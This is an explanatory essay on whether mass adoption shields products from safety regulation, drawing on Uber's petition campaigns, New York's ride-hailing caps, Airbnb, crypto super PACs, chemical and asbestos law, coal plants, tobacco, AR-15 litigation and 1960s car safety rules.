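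The 75 per cent figure is less dramatic than it sounds because most states imposed few of the rules. By 2019, 49 states had legalised ride-hailing. Of these, 14 required the inspections, ten the extra licence, ten the higher insurance and five the fingerprints, an average of less than one rule per state. No state had all four. In a simpler version of the statistical model, a petition was associated with about half an additional rule.

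These numbers are hard to interpret because Uber may have petitioned mainly in states where it was in trouble, and those states might have passed strict rules anyway. Wen and colleagues tried to correct for this by using protests by Airbnb hosts as an instrument, meaning something that predicts where Uber would petition but has no other influence on ride-hailing law. Airbnb grew and faced bans at about the same time as Uber and also concentrated on large cities, so its hosts tended to protest where Uber petitioned. But Airbnb wanted different bills, which went to different committees. They first used the protests to estimate how likely a petition was in each state and year. Then, to account for hidden reasons Uber might have had for petitioning, they added to their main model the part of Uber's behaviour that this estimate could not explain.

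They still make no causal claim, and they concede that the legislative results for ride-hailing and home-sharing, the two biggest industries of their kind, may be connected. A state whose politicians distrusted technology companies in general could have provoked both the Airbnb protests and the Uber petitions, then written strict rules for its own reasons, and the instrument would not detect this.

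If petitions did lead to stricter rules, one possible reason is that receiving many messages reminds legislators that voters are watching, so they side with passengers when passengers' interests differ from the company's. Consistent with this, petitions were associated with both more legalisation and stricter rules where the parties were closely matched in the legislature. Petitions may also attract reporters, who write about assaults and crashes as well as convenience. Where the press had covered such incidents more heavily in the previous year, petitions did less for legalisation and were associated with stricter rules.

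Users may also have asked for things that Uber didn't want. In 54 per cent of the campaigns, users could edit the message before sending it, and only these campaigns were significantly associated with stricter rules. But Wen and colleagues could not read the messages, and both estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could be due to chance. They found no support for another explanation, that Uber accepted strict rules in exchange for becoming legal. Petitions were also associated with stricter rules among the rules that states passed after legalisation, when Uber no longer had that reason to accept them.

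These findings fit what happened with seat belts and sweeteners. Passengers wanted the app, but a fingerprint check on the driver took nothing away from them. In a 2016 survey, 76 per cent of users called consumer insurance, driver registration and vehicle identification plates essential to public safety. A company can probably rely on its users to fight a ban, or anything they see as a ban, but it has less reason to expect their help against rules that make the product safer at the company's expense.

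The number of people who signed a petition also made no detectable difference to either outcome. The counts were rough because Wen and colleagues had to piece them together from archived web pages and news reports. Still, if a company becomes harder to regulate as its user base grows, one would expect larger petitions to achieve more.

Uber's petitions peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while the number of its lobbyists kept growing. Wen and colleagues suspect that Uber had learned the disadvantages of involving the public. It may also have been running out of states that had not yet legalised ride-hailing.

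### New York's two attempts to cap ride-hailing

New York tried twice to cap the number of ride-hailing cars, so Uber can be compared at two sizes in the same city. The cap targeted traffic and, later, drivers' incomes, so it was only loosely a safety rule. But Uber fought it with the methods a company would use against a stricter kind of rule.

In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to limit how many cars ride-hailing companies could add each year. Uber put a "de Blasio" button in its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait for a car and then sent them to a petition. It also offered free rides to people who would protest at City Hall, and users sent the city more than 20,000 emails in five days. In television advertisements, drivers said Uber had rescued them from unemployment, and the company said the cap would eliminate 10,000 jobs. De Blasio dropped the plan in July after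 council members and Governor Andrew Cuomo turned against it, as City & State New York recounts. *Uber wins round 1 in fight with NYC mayor* (Kokalitcheva, 2015) described this as the first round of the fight, which did continue.

In August 2018 New York's city council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing new licences for a year. Around 80,000 ride-hailing cars were then making 17 million trips a month (Fleishman, 2018, *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers*). For 2015, when Uber seemed unbeatable, the Express Tribune gives a taxi commission figure of 12,600 ride-hailing cars, while City & State New York puts the number linked to Uber alone at about 21,000. The council therefore regulated the service when it was roughly four to six times as large as in 2015.

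Uber had lost many of its allies by then. Its drivers had opposed the cap in 2015, but many supported the new one, because every additional car reduced their earnings and Uber had cut fares at least twice in the meantime. At least six of the city's taxi drivers had killed themselves within several months, and friends and relatives blamed how hard it was to make a living with so many cars on the road. The council speaker, Corey Johnson, based his case mainly on these deaths, according to WRAL's *3 Years Ago, Uber Beat Back a Cap on Vehicles. What's Changed?* Cuomo did not oppose the cap this time. Johnson had opposed a cap in 2015, and Gothamist's *New York City Council Passes Year-Long Cap On Uber* reports that he now said he deserved "demerits" for misunderstanding the issue. Bruce Schaller, a leading expert on ride-hailing in the city, had also changed his mind, pointing out that there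 had been only about 15,000 of the cars when he opposed the first cap.

Passengers did not rally either. Growth had made them less inclined to resist a limit on new cars. The Los Angeles Times (2018) suggested that with so many cars on the road, nobody was worried about finding one. A limit would have seemed threatening in 2015, when many New Yorkers still wanted more cars, but by 2018 it left everyone with the service they were used to. Johnson repeated in public that the number of cars would stay the same.

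Uber had also made enemies with its 2015 campaign. Council member Karen Koslowitz remembered fliers in which Uber said she wanted to kill 10,000 jobs. "Uber lies. Uber really lies," she said, and she voted for the cap. Some people at Uber's headquarters thought the 2015 victory had led to this defeat.

Bradley Tusk, who had helped run the first campaign, had a different explanation. He thought Uber's new chief executive, whom the board had brought in to calm things down after a year of scandals, was no longer able or willing to fight. Tusk had an obvious interest in this explanation, but it may be partly right. Uber chose not to attack the mayor as it had before, and worked with civil rights leaders who argued that a cap would hurt minority passengers outside Manhattan. It also had less to lose in 2018, because a freeze would make it harder for new competitors to enter.

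The second cap therefore came late, and it was weaker in one respect. Most of the cars that the first cap would have limited had already arrived, and the council did not try to remove them. The new law went further in other respects. It required the city to set minimum pay for drivers, which the New York City Office of the Mayor expected to raise their take-home pay by about 20 per cent, or more than $6,000 a year (*Mayor de Blasio, City Council, Advocates Celebrate Passage of For-Hire Vehicles Legislation*, 2018). The city extended the freeze after the first year.

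### Short-term rentals

New York was harsher with Airbnb. Since 2010, state law had banned renting out whole flats in most apartment buildings for less than 30 days, but many hosts did it anyway, and inspectors had to find them one at a time. In January 2022, the city adopted a law that required hosts to register, be at home during the stay and take no more than two guests. It also barred Airbnb and similar sites from processing payments for unregistered hosts. Officials began to enforce the law in September 2023.

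Most of the effect came from putting this duty on the sites. Airbnb's listings for short stays in New York fell from about 22,000 in August 2023 to little more than 3,000 by early October. Some hosts switched to stays of 30 days or more, which remained legal, and others looked for guests through less formal channels. A single city removed most of Airbnb's local short-stay listings within weeks, even though the company had millions of customers and a stock market listing and was, by any ordinary standard, already too big to ban.

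One likely reason is that most guests at New York Airbnbs live elsewhere and can't vote in New York. Barry and Pollman's advice about knowing where users live applies here, since a company with many customers may have few in the place about to regulate it. The hosts did live in New York, but so did the tenants who blamed them for high rents and the hotel workers whose union wanted strict rules. Airbnb also had hosts on its side in San Francisco in 2015 and won, but in a 2017 settlement it agreed to help the city enforce its registration rules.

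In both New York cases, people who had been hurt by the company's growth, or thought they had been, were better organised by the time the city acted. Taxi drivers and hotel workers already had organisations that could lobby, but passengers at risk from a badly checked driver have nothing similar. The cities' success with congestion and housing may therefore make safety rules for such people look easier to pass than they are.

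### Cryptocurrency: money instead of users

Cryptocurrency companies have had fewer users to mobilise. In the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2023, about 7 per cent of American adults said they had used or held cryptocurrency in the past year. The companies also needed changes to federal law, which Barry and Pollman considered the hardest kind to change, partly because a sum that would be enormous in a city election can be negligible in a national one.

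The crypto industry responded by spending far more and choosing its races carefully, mainly through a super PAC called Fairshake. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates. Most of Fairshake's money came from the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. About $40 million of this went towards defeating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was sceptical of the crypto industry. After he lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by 11. The money may well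 have helped defeat him, but he could have lost without it.

Fairshake's advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency. Most voters cared little about the subject, and the companies didn't need to change that because they intended their message for other politicians. By not drawing attention to cryptocurrency, they avoided a problem Uber may have had with its petitions, which drew public attention to passenger safety.

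In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on cryptocurrency. It covers stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The Senate had passed it by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122, with many Democrats in favour. The act requires stablecoin issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens and to publish a monthly account of these reserves. But the industry had wanted the act because it made stablecoins clearly legal, and critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren thought its protections were far too weak.

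In the same month, the House passed a broader bill, the CLARITY Act, by 294 votes to 134. It would give much of the oversight of cryptocurrency trading to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. That agency is smaller than the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had sued several of the largest cryptocurrency companies. The Senate had not passed the bill at the start of 2026.

Several things besides Fairshake's money favored the 2025 law. Trump had campaigned as a friend of the industry, his family had its own cryptocurrency businesses, and Republicans controlled both houses. The money probably mattered most to Democrats, who could have blocked the bill in the Senate and had just watched Brown lose. Nobody can know how many of them would have voted differently if he had won.

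Fairshake owed its reputation partly to how it counted its wins. It claimed to have won 91 per cent of its races in 2024 and roughly 92 per cent in 2026. White explains that it spreads fairly small sums among candidates who are going to win anyway, which rewards politicians friendly to the industry and raises its success rate. In 2026 it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported candidates who lost.

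The industry's worst defeat was in Ohio, where Brown ran again in a special election for the Senate and won, despite industry spending against him that White puts at $64 million, well above the 2024 figure. Fairshake also lost three of its four competitive general election races that November, and had earlier spent $10.3 million in a failed attempt to stop Juliana Stratton in Illinois. It did better in competitive primaries, where most of the industry's money supported winners.

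The industry won about half of the close races, but its money may still have had an effect, because some of the losers might have lost by more without it. White argues, however, that the industry's power in Congress depended largely on fear, and politicians now have less reason to be afraid. This should also interest AI companies, some of which have set up their own super PACs.

The elections did not undo the GENIUS Act. To repeal or tighten it, its critics would need majorities in both houses and a president willing to sign the change, so Fairshake had to look unbeatable only until the law passed.

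## How the law protects products already in use

Uber and the vitamin shops had to campaign for their protection, and the cryptocurrency companies had to keep paying for theirs, but the law may also protect a widely used product when no one is currently campaigning for it. Legislators often exempt products already on sale from a new law. Judges sometimes take a product's importance to the economy as a sign that an agency has no power over it. In American gun law, the number of people who own a weapon is part of the argument over whether a state may ban it.

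The most common of these is grandfathering, which exempts products, plants or substances already in use from a new rule. There are decent reasons to do this. Fitting a filter to a finished factory usually costs more than designing one into a new factory, and people who bought something legally expect to keep it. There is also a political reason, because existing factories have owners who can lobby for them and unbuilt factories don't.

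### Existing chemicals and the failed asbestos ban

In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate industrial chemicals. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the agency 90 days in advance, but about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce could stay on the market without review. To restrict one of them, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and then choose the least burdensome rule that would deal with the risk. The agency could order a company to test a chemical, but it usually first needed some evidence of danger, which would ordinarily come from testing.

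In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted only five. Even for new chemicals, companies did not have to do any testing before notifying the agency, and only about 15 per cent of the notices contained any health data. So the exemption explains only part of the act's failure.

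Asbestos was the hardest test of the act. By the 1980s it was well established that asbestos causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The EPA spent ten years preparing a rule to phase out nearly all asbestos products during the 1990s, and published it in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

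The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. They objected that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing and had not evaluated milder options, such as warning labels or workplace exposure limits. They also thought some of the bans cost too much. By the EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe would cost $128 million to $227 million and save about three lives over 13 years. The court remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more Americans in that time than the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. It also faulted the agency for not checking whether brakes made without asbestos were safe.

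Some of this was reasonable criticism of the EPA's work. But the court upheld the ban only for new uses of asbestos and for products that manufacturers had already stopped making. To ban asbestos in uses that were still current, the EPA had to start again. It did not, and it banned no other existing chemical under the act in the next 25 years.

Even without a ban, American use of asbestos fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the late 2010s. Lawsuits by sick workers bankrupted many manufacturers, workplace limits became stricter, and customers no longer wanted asbestos. The failure of the ban therefore caused fewer deaths than one would expect from the length of the delay, but it left the EPA with little reason to think it could ban any less notorious substance.

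### What the 2016 reform changed

Congress rewrote the act in 2016, with large majorities from both parties. The EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome rule. It does not consider cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, only when choosing what to do about the risk. It can order testing more easily. It must also keep at least 20 high-priority existing chemicals under review at a time, and finish each review within about three and a half years.

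That is a small number compared with the number of chemicals the 1976 act left on the market. About 40,000 chemicals are still in active use in the United States, and at the minimum pace the EPA would need some 7,000 years to review them all. Most probably don't need a full review, but the agency has little data for deciding which ones to review.

The reform also contains a new exemption for replacement parts. When the EPA restricts a chemical, it must normally let companies keep supplying parts for cars, aircraft and other complex goods designed before the rule, unless those parts add significantly to the risk. For example, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*, companies may supply aircraft parts that contain the flame retardant decaBDE for as long as the aircraft last, and car parts until 2036 at the latest. The exemption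 protects the installed base, meaning all the units of a technology in use at a given time. Unlike the 1976 exemption, which let companies go on making existing chemicals indefinitely, it ends as the old machines wear out.

In March 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported, but the rule has exemptions. Chlorine manufacturers that rely on asbestos filters have at least five years to replace them, and some have up to twelve. Plants that make titanium dioxide, a white pigment, must remove their asbestos gaskets within five years, but most other chemical plants may keep installed gaskets until they wear out. The steelworkers' union has challenged this last exemption because its members handle the gaskets.

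The EPA's asbestos ban went back to the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down its predecessor. E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban* reports that in 2025 the Trump administration said it would reconsider the ban, then changed its mind three weeks later. In May 2026 chemical manufacturers dropped one of their three objections because the companies concerned were already complying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026). Borst's *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* (2026) reports that at the hearing on 1 June 2026 the judges seemed ready to side with the EPA and asked only whether the industry, union and health groups had a right to sue. ADAO (2026), a campaign group that is a party to the case, quotes the government's lawyer as telling the judges that if the EPA can't ban asbestos, it is hard to see when it could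 ban any chemical.

### Europe demanded the missing data

The European Union began with the same exemption. Companies had to test chemicals that came onto the market after September 1981, but not the roughly 100,000 older ones. These older chemicals made up more than 99 per cent of the volume of chemicals sold. Under a 1993 law, governments, rather than companies, were supposed to assess them. By 2001, when the European Commission proposed replacing the system, governments had chosen only 141 for priority review.

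The replacement, a regulation called REACH, took effect in 2007 and moved the burden of proof from regulators to companies. A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data, however long the chemical has been on sale. A company that doesn't supply the data may not sell the chemical. Existing chemicals got extra time, with deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018. The earliest deadline covered the chemicals that were most hazardous or sold in the largest volumes. By the last deadline, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances.

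Much of the registration data was poor. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment found in 2018 that about a third of the registrations it examined for high-volume chemicals lacked required information. Registering a chemical also doesn't restrict it. Regulators still have to decide which chemicals are dangerous and fight over each restriction, which often takes years. But European companies could no longer benefit from leaving old chemicals untested. Under the American act of 1976, a company that had never tested an old chemical could keep selling it, partly because nobody knew what it did.

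Europe demanded data on existing chemicals through REACH, although it had at least as many of them as the United States and its large chemical industry lobbied hard against the law. This suggests that the number of existing chemicals did not prevent the United States from demanding the same data. Europe also banned almost all new uses of asbestos by 2005, about 19 years before the United States, while letting people keep asbestos products that were already in place.

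### Old coal plants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal emission limits for new and modified power plants. Congress left most other plants to the states, expecting their owners to retire them soon. But a rule that applies only to new plants makes old ones more valuable.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an old plant produces electricity for $30 per megawatt-hour, and this cost rises by $1 a year as the plant ages. A new plant could produce it for $35 without pollution controls and $42 with them. Without a rule, the owner should replace the old plant after five years, when its costs reach $35. If the law requires controls only on new plants, the owner should wait twelve years, until they reach $42. The rule therefore keeps the old plant running for seven more years, during which it pollutes more than the plant that would have replaced it.

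The actual effect seems to have been smaller, at least at first. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, studied 44 private electricity companies from 1969 to 1983 and estimated that stricter rules for new plants had raised the average age of the companies' equipment by 3.29 years, or about 25 per cent. They found no statistically significant effect of this ageing on emissions. In 1983, however, many of the plants were only 20 or 30 years old, and plenty of them were still running in the 2000s. The estimate does not show how much of that later operation was due to the exemption.

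The exemption also produced decades of litigation over what counts as a modification. Owners could do routine maintenance without losing the exemption, so they had a reason to rebuild a plant piece by piece and call each project maintenance. In 1999 the federal government began suing companies that it said had done this.

In 1990 Congress put a national cap on the sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit, and the cap applied to old plants as well as new ones. From 1995 the largest polluters needed an allowance for each ton they emitted, and almost all the others did from 2000. Congress still favoured existing plants by giving them most of the allowances, based on how much fuel they had burned in the 1980s, but the number of allowances was fixed and plants could sell them. By 2010, with some help from later rules, power plants emitted about a third as much sulphur dioxide as in 1990.

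### Tobacco before the Supreme Court

The chemical and coal exemptions were written into the laws. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 had no such exemption for cigarettes, and it lets the FDA regulate any product "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Yet for decades the FDA said it had no power over cigarettes unless a company made medical claims for them. It changed its position in 1996, under Commissioner David Kessler. By then, internal company documents had shown that manufacturers designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine, so the FDA concluded that nicotine was a drug and the cigarette a device for taking it. It issued rules to stop sales to minors and restrict advertising that appealed to them.

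The manufacturers sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's argument for the majority went roughly as follows:

1. The 1938 act requires the FDA to make sure that the drugs and devices it regulates are safe for their intended use.
2. The FDA itself had found that tobacco was unsafe and killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. If cigarettes came under the act, the agency would have to take them off the market.
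3. Congress did not want that. Since 1965 it had passed six laws on tobacco, covering matters such as warning labels, and all of them assumed that sales would continue. An older law called tobacco one of the country's "greatest basic industries".
4. Cigarettes therefore could not come under the act at all, and the FDA had no power even over sales to children.

The FDA had tried to avoid the second step. It argued that leaving cigarettes on sale was safer than banning them, because tens of millions of people were addicted and many would suffer withdrawal or turn to a black market. O'Connor replied that the act required the FDA to consider whether the product was safe, not whether banning it would be worse. In effect, the FDA would not ban cigarettes because so many people used them, and because it would not ban them, it could not regulate them in any other way.

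Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that cigarettes plainly fit the act's definition and that the act let the FDA choose a remedy short of a ban. On the majority's reading, a slightly less deadly cigarette would have been easier to regulate, which does seem strange. But the majority had a fair point that Congress had spent 35 years writing separate laws on tobacco and had repeatedly declined to give the FDA the power to regulate it.

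O'Connor also doubted that Congress would have handed over a decision of such "economic and political significance" without saying so clearly. Later courts turned this remark into the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court relied on it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the EPA from using an old section of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. Under the doctrine, as more people and businesses depend on a product, regulating it becomes more economically and politically significant, so an agency is less likely to be able to regulate it under a law written before the product was widely used.

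### What the 2009 tobacco law still forbids

Nine years after the Supreme Court's ruling, Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The act gave the FDA power over the contents of cigarettes, their advertising and the approval of new ones, and itself banned fruit, sweet and most other flavours. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, supported the bill, while its smaller rivals complained that advertising limits would preserve its lead.

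The act also bars the FDA from taking some of the measures that would do most to reduce smoking. The agency cannot ban all cigarettes or any of several other classes of tobacco product. It can require less nicotine in these products, but not zero. It also cannot make cigarettes prescription-only or stop one type of shop, such as pharmacies, from selling them in person.

American tobacco law also has a grandfather clause. A tobacco product that was on the American market on 15 February 2007 needs no approval from the FDA, but a newer one does unless it is substantially equivalent to an older one. Almost all electronic cigarettes arrived after that date, so a company must show that a new one is appropriate for the protection of public health. Older cigarettes such as Marlboros don't have to meet that standard. This may discourage smokers from switching to something less harmful, much as strict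 rules for new power plants kept the old ones running.

Within these limits the FDA still has considerable power. In January 2025 it proposed capping nicotine in cigarettes at 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, compared with well over 10 in typical brands, to make them barely addictive, if at all. If such a rule survived, cigarettes would remain legal, but most smokers might lose their reason to buy them. The agency has not managed to ban menthol, which Congress left out of the 2009 flavour ban. It proposed a ban in 2022, but the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

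Smoking still fell, from 42 per cent of American adults in 1965 to about 11 per cent in 2022. Taxes, indoor smoking bans and public knowledge of the risks caused much of the decline, and none of them required the FDA to have power over cigarettes.

### Guns in common use

US courts openly consider how many guns of a given type are in circulation when deciding whether the law protects them. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Second Amendment gives individuals a right to own guns for self-defence, and struck down Washington's ban on keeping handguns at home. Relying on a 1939 case, Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned for the majority that militia members in the founders' time brought the ordinary weapons they had at home. He concluded that the right covers weapons in "common use" for lawful purposes today, but not "dangerous and unusual" ones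 such as machine guns. Because Americans chose handguns more than any other weapon to defend their homes, he wrote, a city could not ban them.

Breyer dissented again. He wrote that, under the majority's reasoning, if someone invents a very dangerous weapon that is useful for self-defence, lawmakers "had better ban it immediately", because they will lose the power to do so once it becomes popular. He called this reasoning circular because the majority decided which laws were permissible by looking at what existing laws permitted. In *Heller's Catch-22*, Winkler compared the decision to the self-contradictory military rule in Joseph Heller's novel.

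Regulation can also keep a product rare, and that rarity can then be used to justify banning it. Machine guns are unusual in civilian hands largely because Congress taxed and registered them in 1934 and stopped the sale of new ones to the public in 1986. A federal appeals court pointed this out in 2015, in *Friedman v. City of Highland Park*. The court noted that the Tommy gun had been all too common in Chicago during Prohibition, and considered it absurd to uphold a ban because the ban itself had kept the weapon rare.

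The Supreme Court is now considering whether, under this test, the Constitution guarantees a right to own the AR-15 and similar semiautomatic rifles, which fire one shot for each pull of the trigger (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *SCOTUS Gun Watch 7/27/2026*, 2026). Connecticut and about ten other states ban these rifles, as does Cook County in Illinois.

The challengers rely heavily on numbers, citing in their brief an estimate by the gun industry's trade association that 32.1 million rifles of this kind entered the American market between 1990 and 2023. Louis Klarevas, an expert witness in several cases over such bans, argues in the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Are AR-15s in Common Use?* (2026) that the sources for these counts are too flawed to rely on. At the hearing on 2 December 2026, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked what population the count should be measured against, since fewer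 than a third of Americans own any gun and fewer still own a rifle. She also asked how often people had used an AR-15 in self-defence. Cook County argues in its brief that a weapon's popularity does not protect it from regulation.

Chief Justice John Roberts raised Breyer's problem when he asked Peter Patterson, who represented the challengers, whether a state could ban a rifle before many people had bought it, according to Balls & Strikes' *The Conservative Justices Think Lawmakers Should Be Powerless to Stop School Shootings* (2026). Patterson said no, because a weapon does not have to earn the status of common use. His position answers the charge of circularity, since a ban would be equally invalid before and after the weapon caught on. But it also makes popularity nearly irrelevant to the test, and Roberts replied that in that case "common use" didn't seem to make much sense.

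Patterson also suggested that "common" might refer to the common people and the weapons they judge suitable. The Trump administration's lawyer, John Sauer, argued similarly that the people, not the government, should decide what is too dangerous. On this view, counting guns shows what the public has decided, and a right that depended on official approval would be weak. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the public also makes decisions by electing legislators, and Connecticut's legislators had voted for a ban.

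Connecticut first restricted these rifles in 1993, before Americans had bought most of the 32.1 million. Congress banned many of them the following year, exempting those people already owned, but let the ban expire in 2004. If the Court now rules that AR-15s are too common nationwide to ban, Connecticut will lose its law largely because of what people bought in other states, even though it acted early.

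Elizabeth Prelogar, the lawyer defending the bans, argued that the Court should consider how dangerous a weapon is, citing a long tradition of restricting unusually dangerous ones. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also objected to this argument, observing that nearly everything Prelogar said about AR-15s would apply to semiautomatic handguns, which *Heller* protects, according to Gooding (2026), in *Amy Coney Barrett confronts gun rights lawyer on 'social problem' of AR-15s*. The figures partly support Barrett. According to Bragg (2026), in *Supreme Court asks*, police reports linked handguns to 53 per cent of gun murders in 2024 and all types of rifle to 3 per cent, although assault weapons were present in about 30 per cent of fatal public mass shootings between 1966 and 2023. Handguns kill more Americans than any other weapon, but they have the firmest legal protection because so many people own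 them.

The Court should rule by the summer of 2027. In *The Supreme Court Is Closely Divided on AR-15 Bans*, Ford (2026) thought the justices were generally sceptical of the bans, but found Roberts and Barrett unwilling to embrace the challengers' arguments. Four other conservative justices have shown sympathy for the challengers or an interest in hearing such a case so, as Bragg notes, the challengers would need to win over only one of Roberts and Barrett.

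### Which protections a legislature can remove

Congress can end a grandfather clause by passing another law, as it did for sulphur dioxide after 20 years and for chemicals after 40. The legal immunity of online platforms is also statutory, so Congress could repeal it the same way. Owners may demand compensation, but American courts have seldom required it when a government bans something harmful. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court let Kansas prohibit brewing without paying a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value. The difficulty is political, because a majority has to vote to impose costs on people who have so far been exempt. Until it does, the exemption stays in force without anyone having to defend it.

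A legislature can also override a court's narrow reading of an agency's powers, as Congress did with tobacco. It cannot easily stop judges from applying the major questions doctrine to other old laws, but it can pass new laws that state plainly what an agency may do. A country whose legislature rarely acts will depend on old statutes, which courts read narrowly when a product has become important.

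No legislature can remove the protection for guns in common use. That would take a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. This fully forecloses at least one kind of handgun regulation, a ban on keeping them at home. But the protection depends on a constitutional right that does not cover most products. The First Amendment protects books and films, but a film does not gain protection by becoming more popular.

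Even for guns, this protection may rule out only bans. Patterson conceded that states could keep guns out of schools, restrict carrying them, disarm violent felons and pass "red flag" laws, which let courts take guns from people who seem dangerous. Dorf (2026), in *Will the Supreme Court Really Announce a Right to Possess Assault Rifles?*, reports that Barrett suggested she might let states "regulate the heck out of" semiautomatic rifles. Justice Elena Kagan took this up as a possible compromise under which states could do almost anything except forbid people to own one.

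## How safety rules have followed mass adoption

Few products are protected by a constitutional right, and governments have imposed strict rules on several that nearly everyone was already using. Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that this is the usual pattern in environmental and safety policy. Supporters of a rule often lose "in the first round or two", he writes, but their chances improve over time for two reasons. The harm grows with the number of cars or factories, so it becomes harder to dismiss as too small to matter. A long argument about whether a control is feasible also gives engineers a reason to try it, and opponents lose one of their best arguments once somebody shows that it works at a moderate price.

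For Parson, late control counts as a success only if the environment can withstand the delay without collapse or irreversible change. He expects longer delays when scientists discover a new way for something to do harm, as they did with smog and acid rain, because honest scientific doubt then mixes with doubts raised by companies defending their products. He also expects trouble with technologies whose harm depends mainly on how people use them, such as smartphones, and with loose collections of techniques under one name, such as artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. A rule aimed at the name can restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones, and researchers can work around it, as they did with early bans on cloning.

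Parson admits that he is generalizing broadly, and he doesn't count cases. Cars, medicines, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer all came under strict rules after mass adoption. These examples are far from a random sample, so they show that control sometimes follows mass adoption and what it took, but not how often this happens.

### American cars, 1966

Americans owned more than 75 million cars by 1966. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, quote a Senate report's figure that one in six Americans worked in making cars, supplying parts or servicing vehicles. This large constituency did not prevent regulation, which suggests that size alone is not enough to do so.

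Mass adoption of the car more or less prevented safety regulation for decades. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history for the Federal Highway Administration, describes how the industry supported better roads and better drivers while it made cars bigger and faster. Ford tried selling a car with extra safety features in 1956, and when it sold badly, carmakers concluded that safety didn't sell. In April 1959, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, and a young lawyer called Ralph Nader each published an article arguing that the car was at fault as well as the driver. Congress took another seven years to act. In *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety* (LBJ Library, 1966), President Lyndon Johnson put the century's road death toll at more than 1.5 million, including 50,000 in the previous year.

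General Motors helped bring about the auto safety law it was trying to avoid. Shortly before Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the Corvair and much else, the company arranged for private detectives to look for ways to discredit him. In February 1966, the day after Nader testified to a Senate subcommittee, two men asked a guard at the Capitol where he had gone. When the subcommittee's staff director heard about this, he told the chairman, Abraham Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." In March the head of General Motors apologised to Nader at a nationally televised hearing.

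Both houses passed the bill without a vote against it. Congress would probably have passed some law even without the scandal, since Ribicoff had been holding hearings for a year and Johnson had sent Congress his own proposals a week before General Motors admitted to the investigation. The scandal may have affected the law's strength more than its passage. The University of Delaware Library describes the final act as much more stringent than the bill Johnson had sent.

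Nader's argument also made the law easy for motorists to accept. He told the senators that drivers would always make mistakes, so the car should protect them when they did. This put the duty on a handful of manufacturers and required nothing of drivers, unlike the speed governor or the ignition interlock. Manufacturers found the law harder to accept. According to The Long and Short's *What Ralph Nader taught us about car safety*, Henry Ford II called many of the first standards unreasonable and warned that his company might have to close, though it is still in business.

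The industry had more success after the law passed. NHTSA, the agency Congress created to write the standards, lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, which NHTSA could hardly supply for technologies that few cars yet had. The agency turned to recalling defective cars. Judges readily upheld the recalls, but recalls address only a small share of accidents. By the agency's own account, no major new standard for passenger cars took effect between 1974 and 1986. Mashaw and Harfst think air bags were ready for mass use many years before NHTSA finally required them, and that thousands of people died in the meantime.

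Even so, the cumulative effect looks very large. Kahane estimates in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. He starts with the people who died and uses NHTSA's estimates of how well each device works to calculate how many more would have died without it. For example, if 381 belted drivers died in frontal collisions in cars with air bags, 510 would have died without the air bags, 879 without air bags or belts, and 1,000 if the cars had also had the rigid steering columns of 1960. The three devices together would therefore have saved 619 people.

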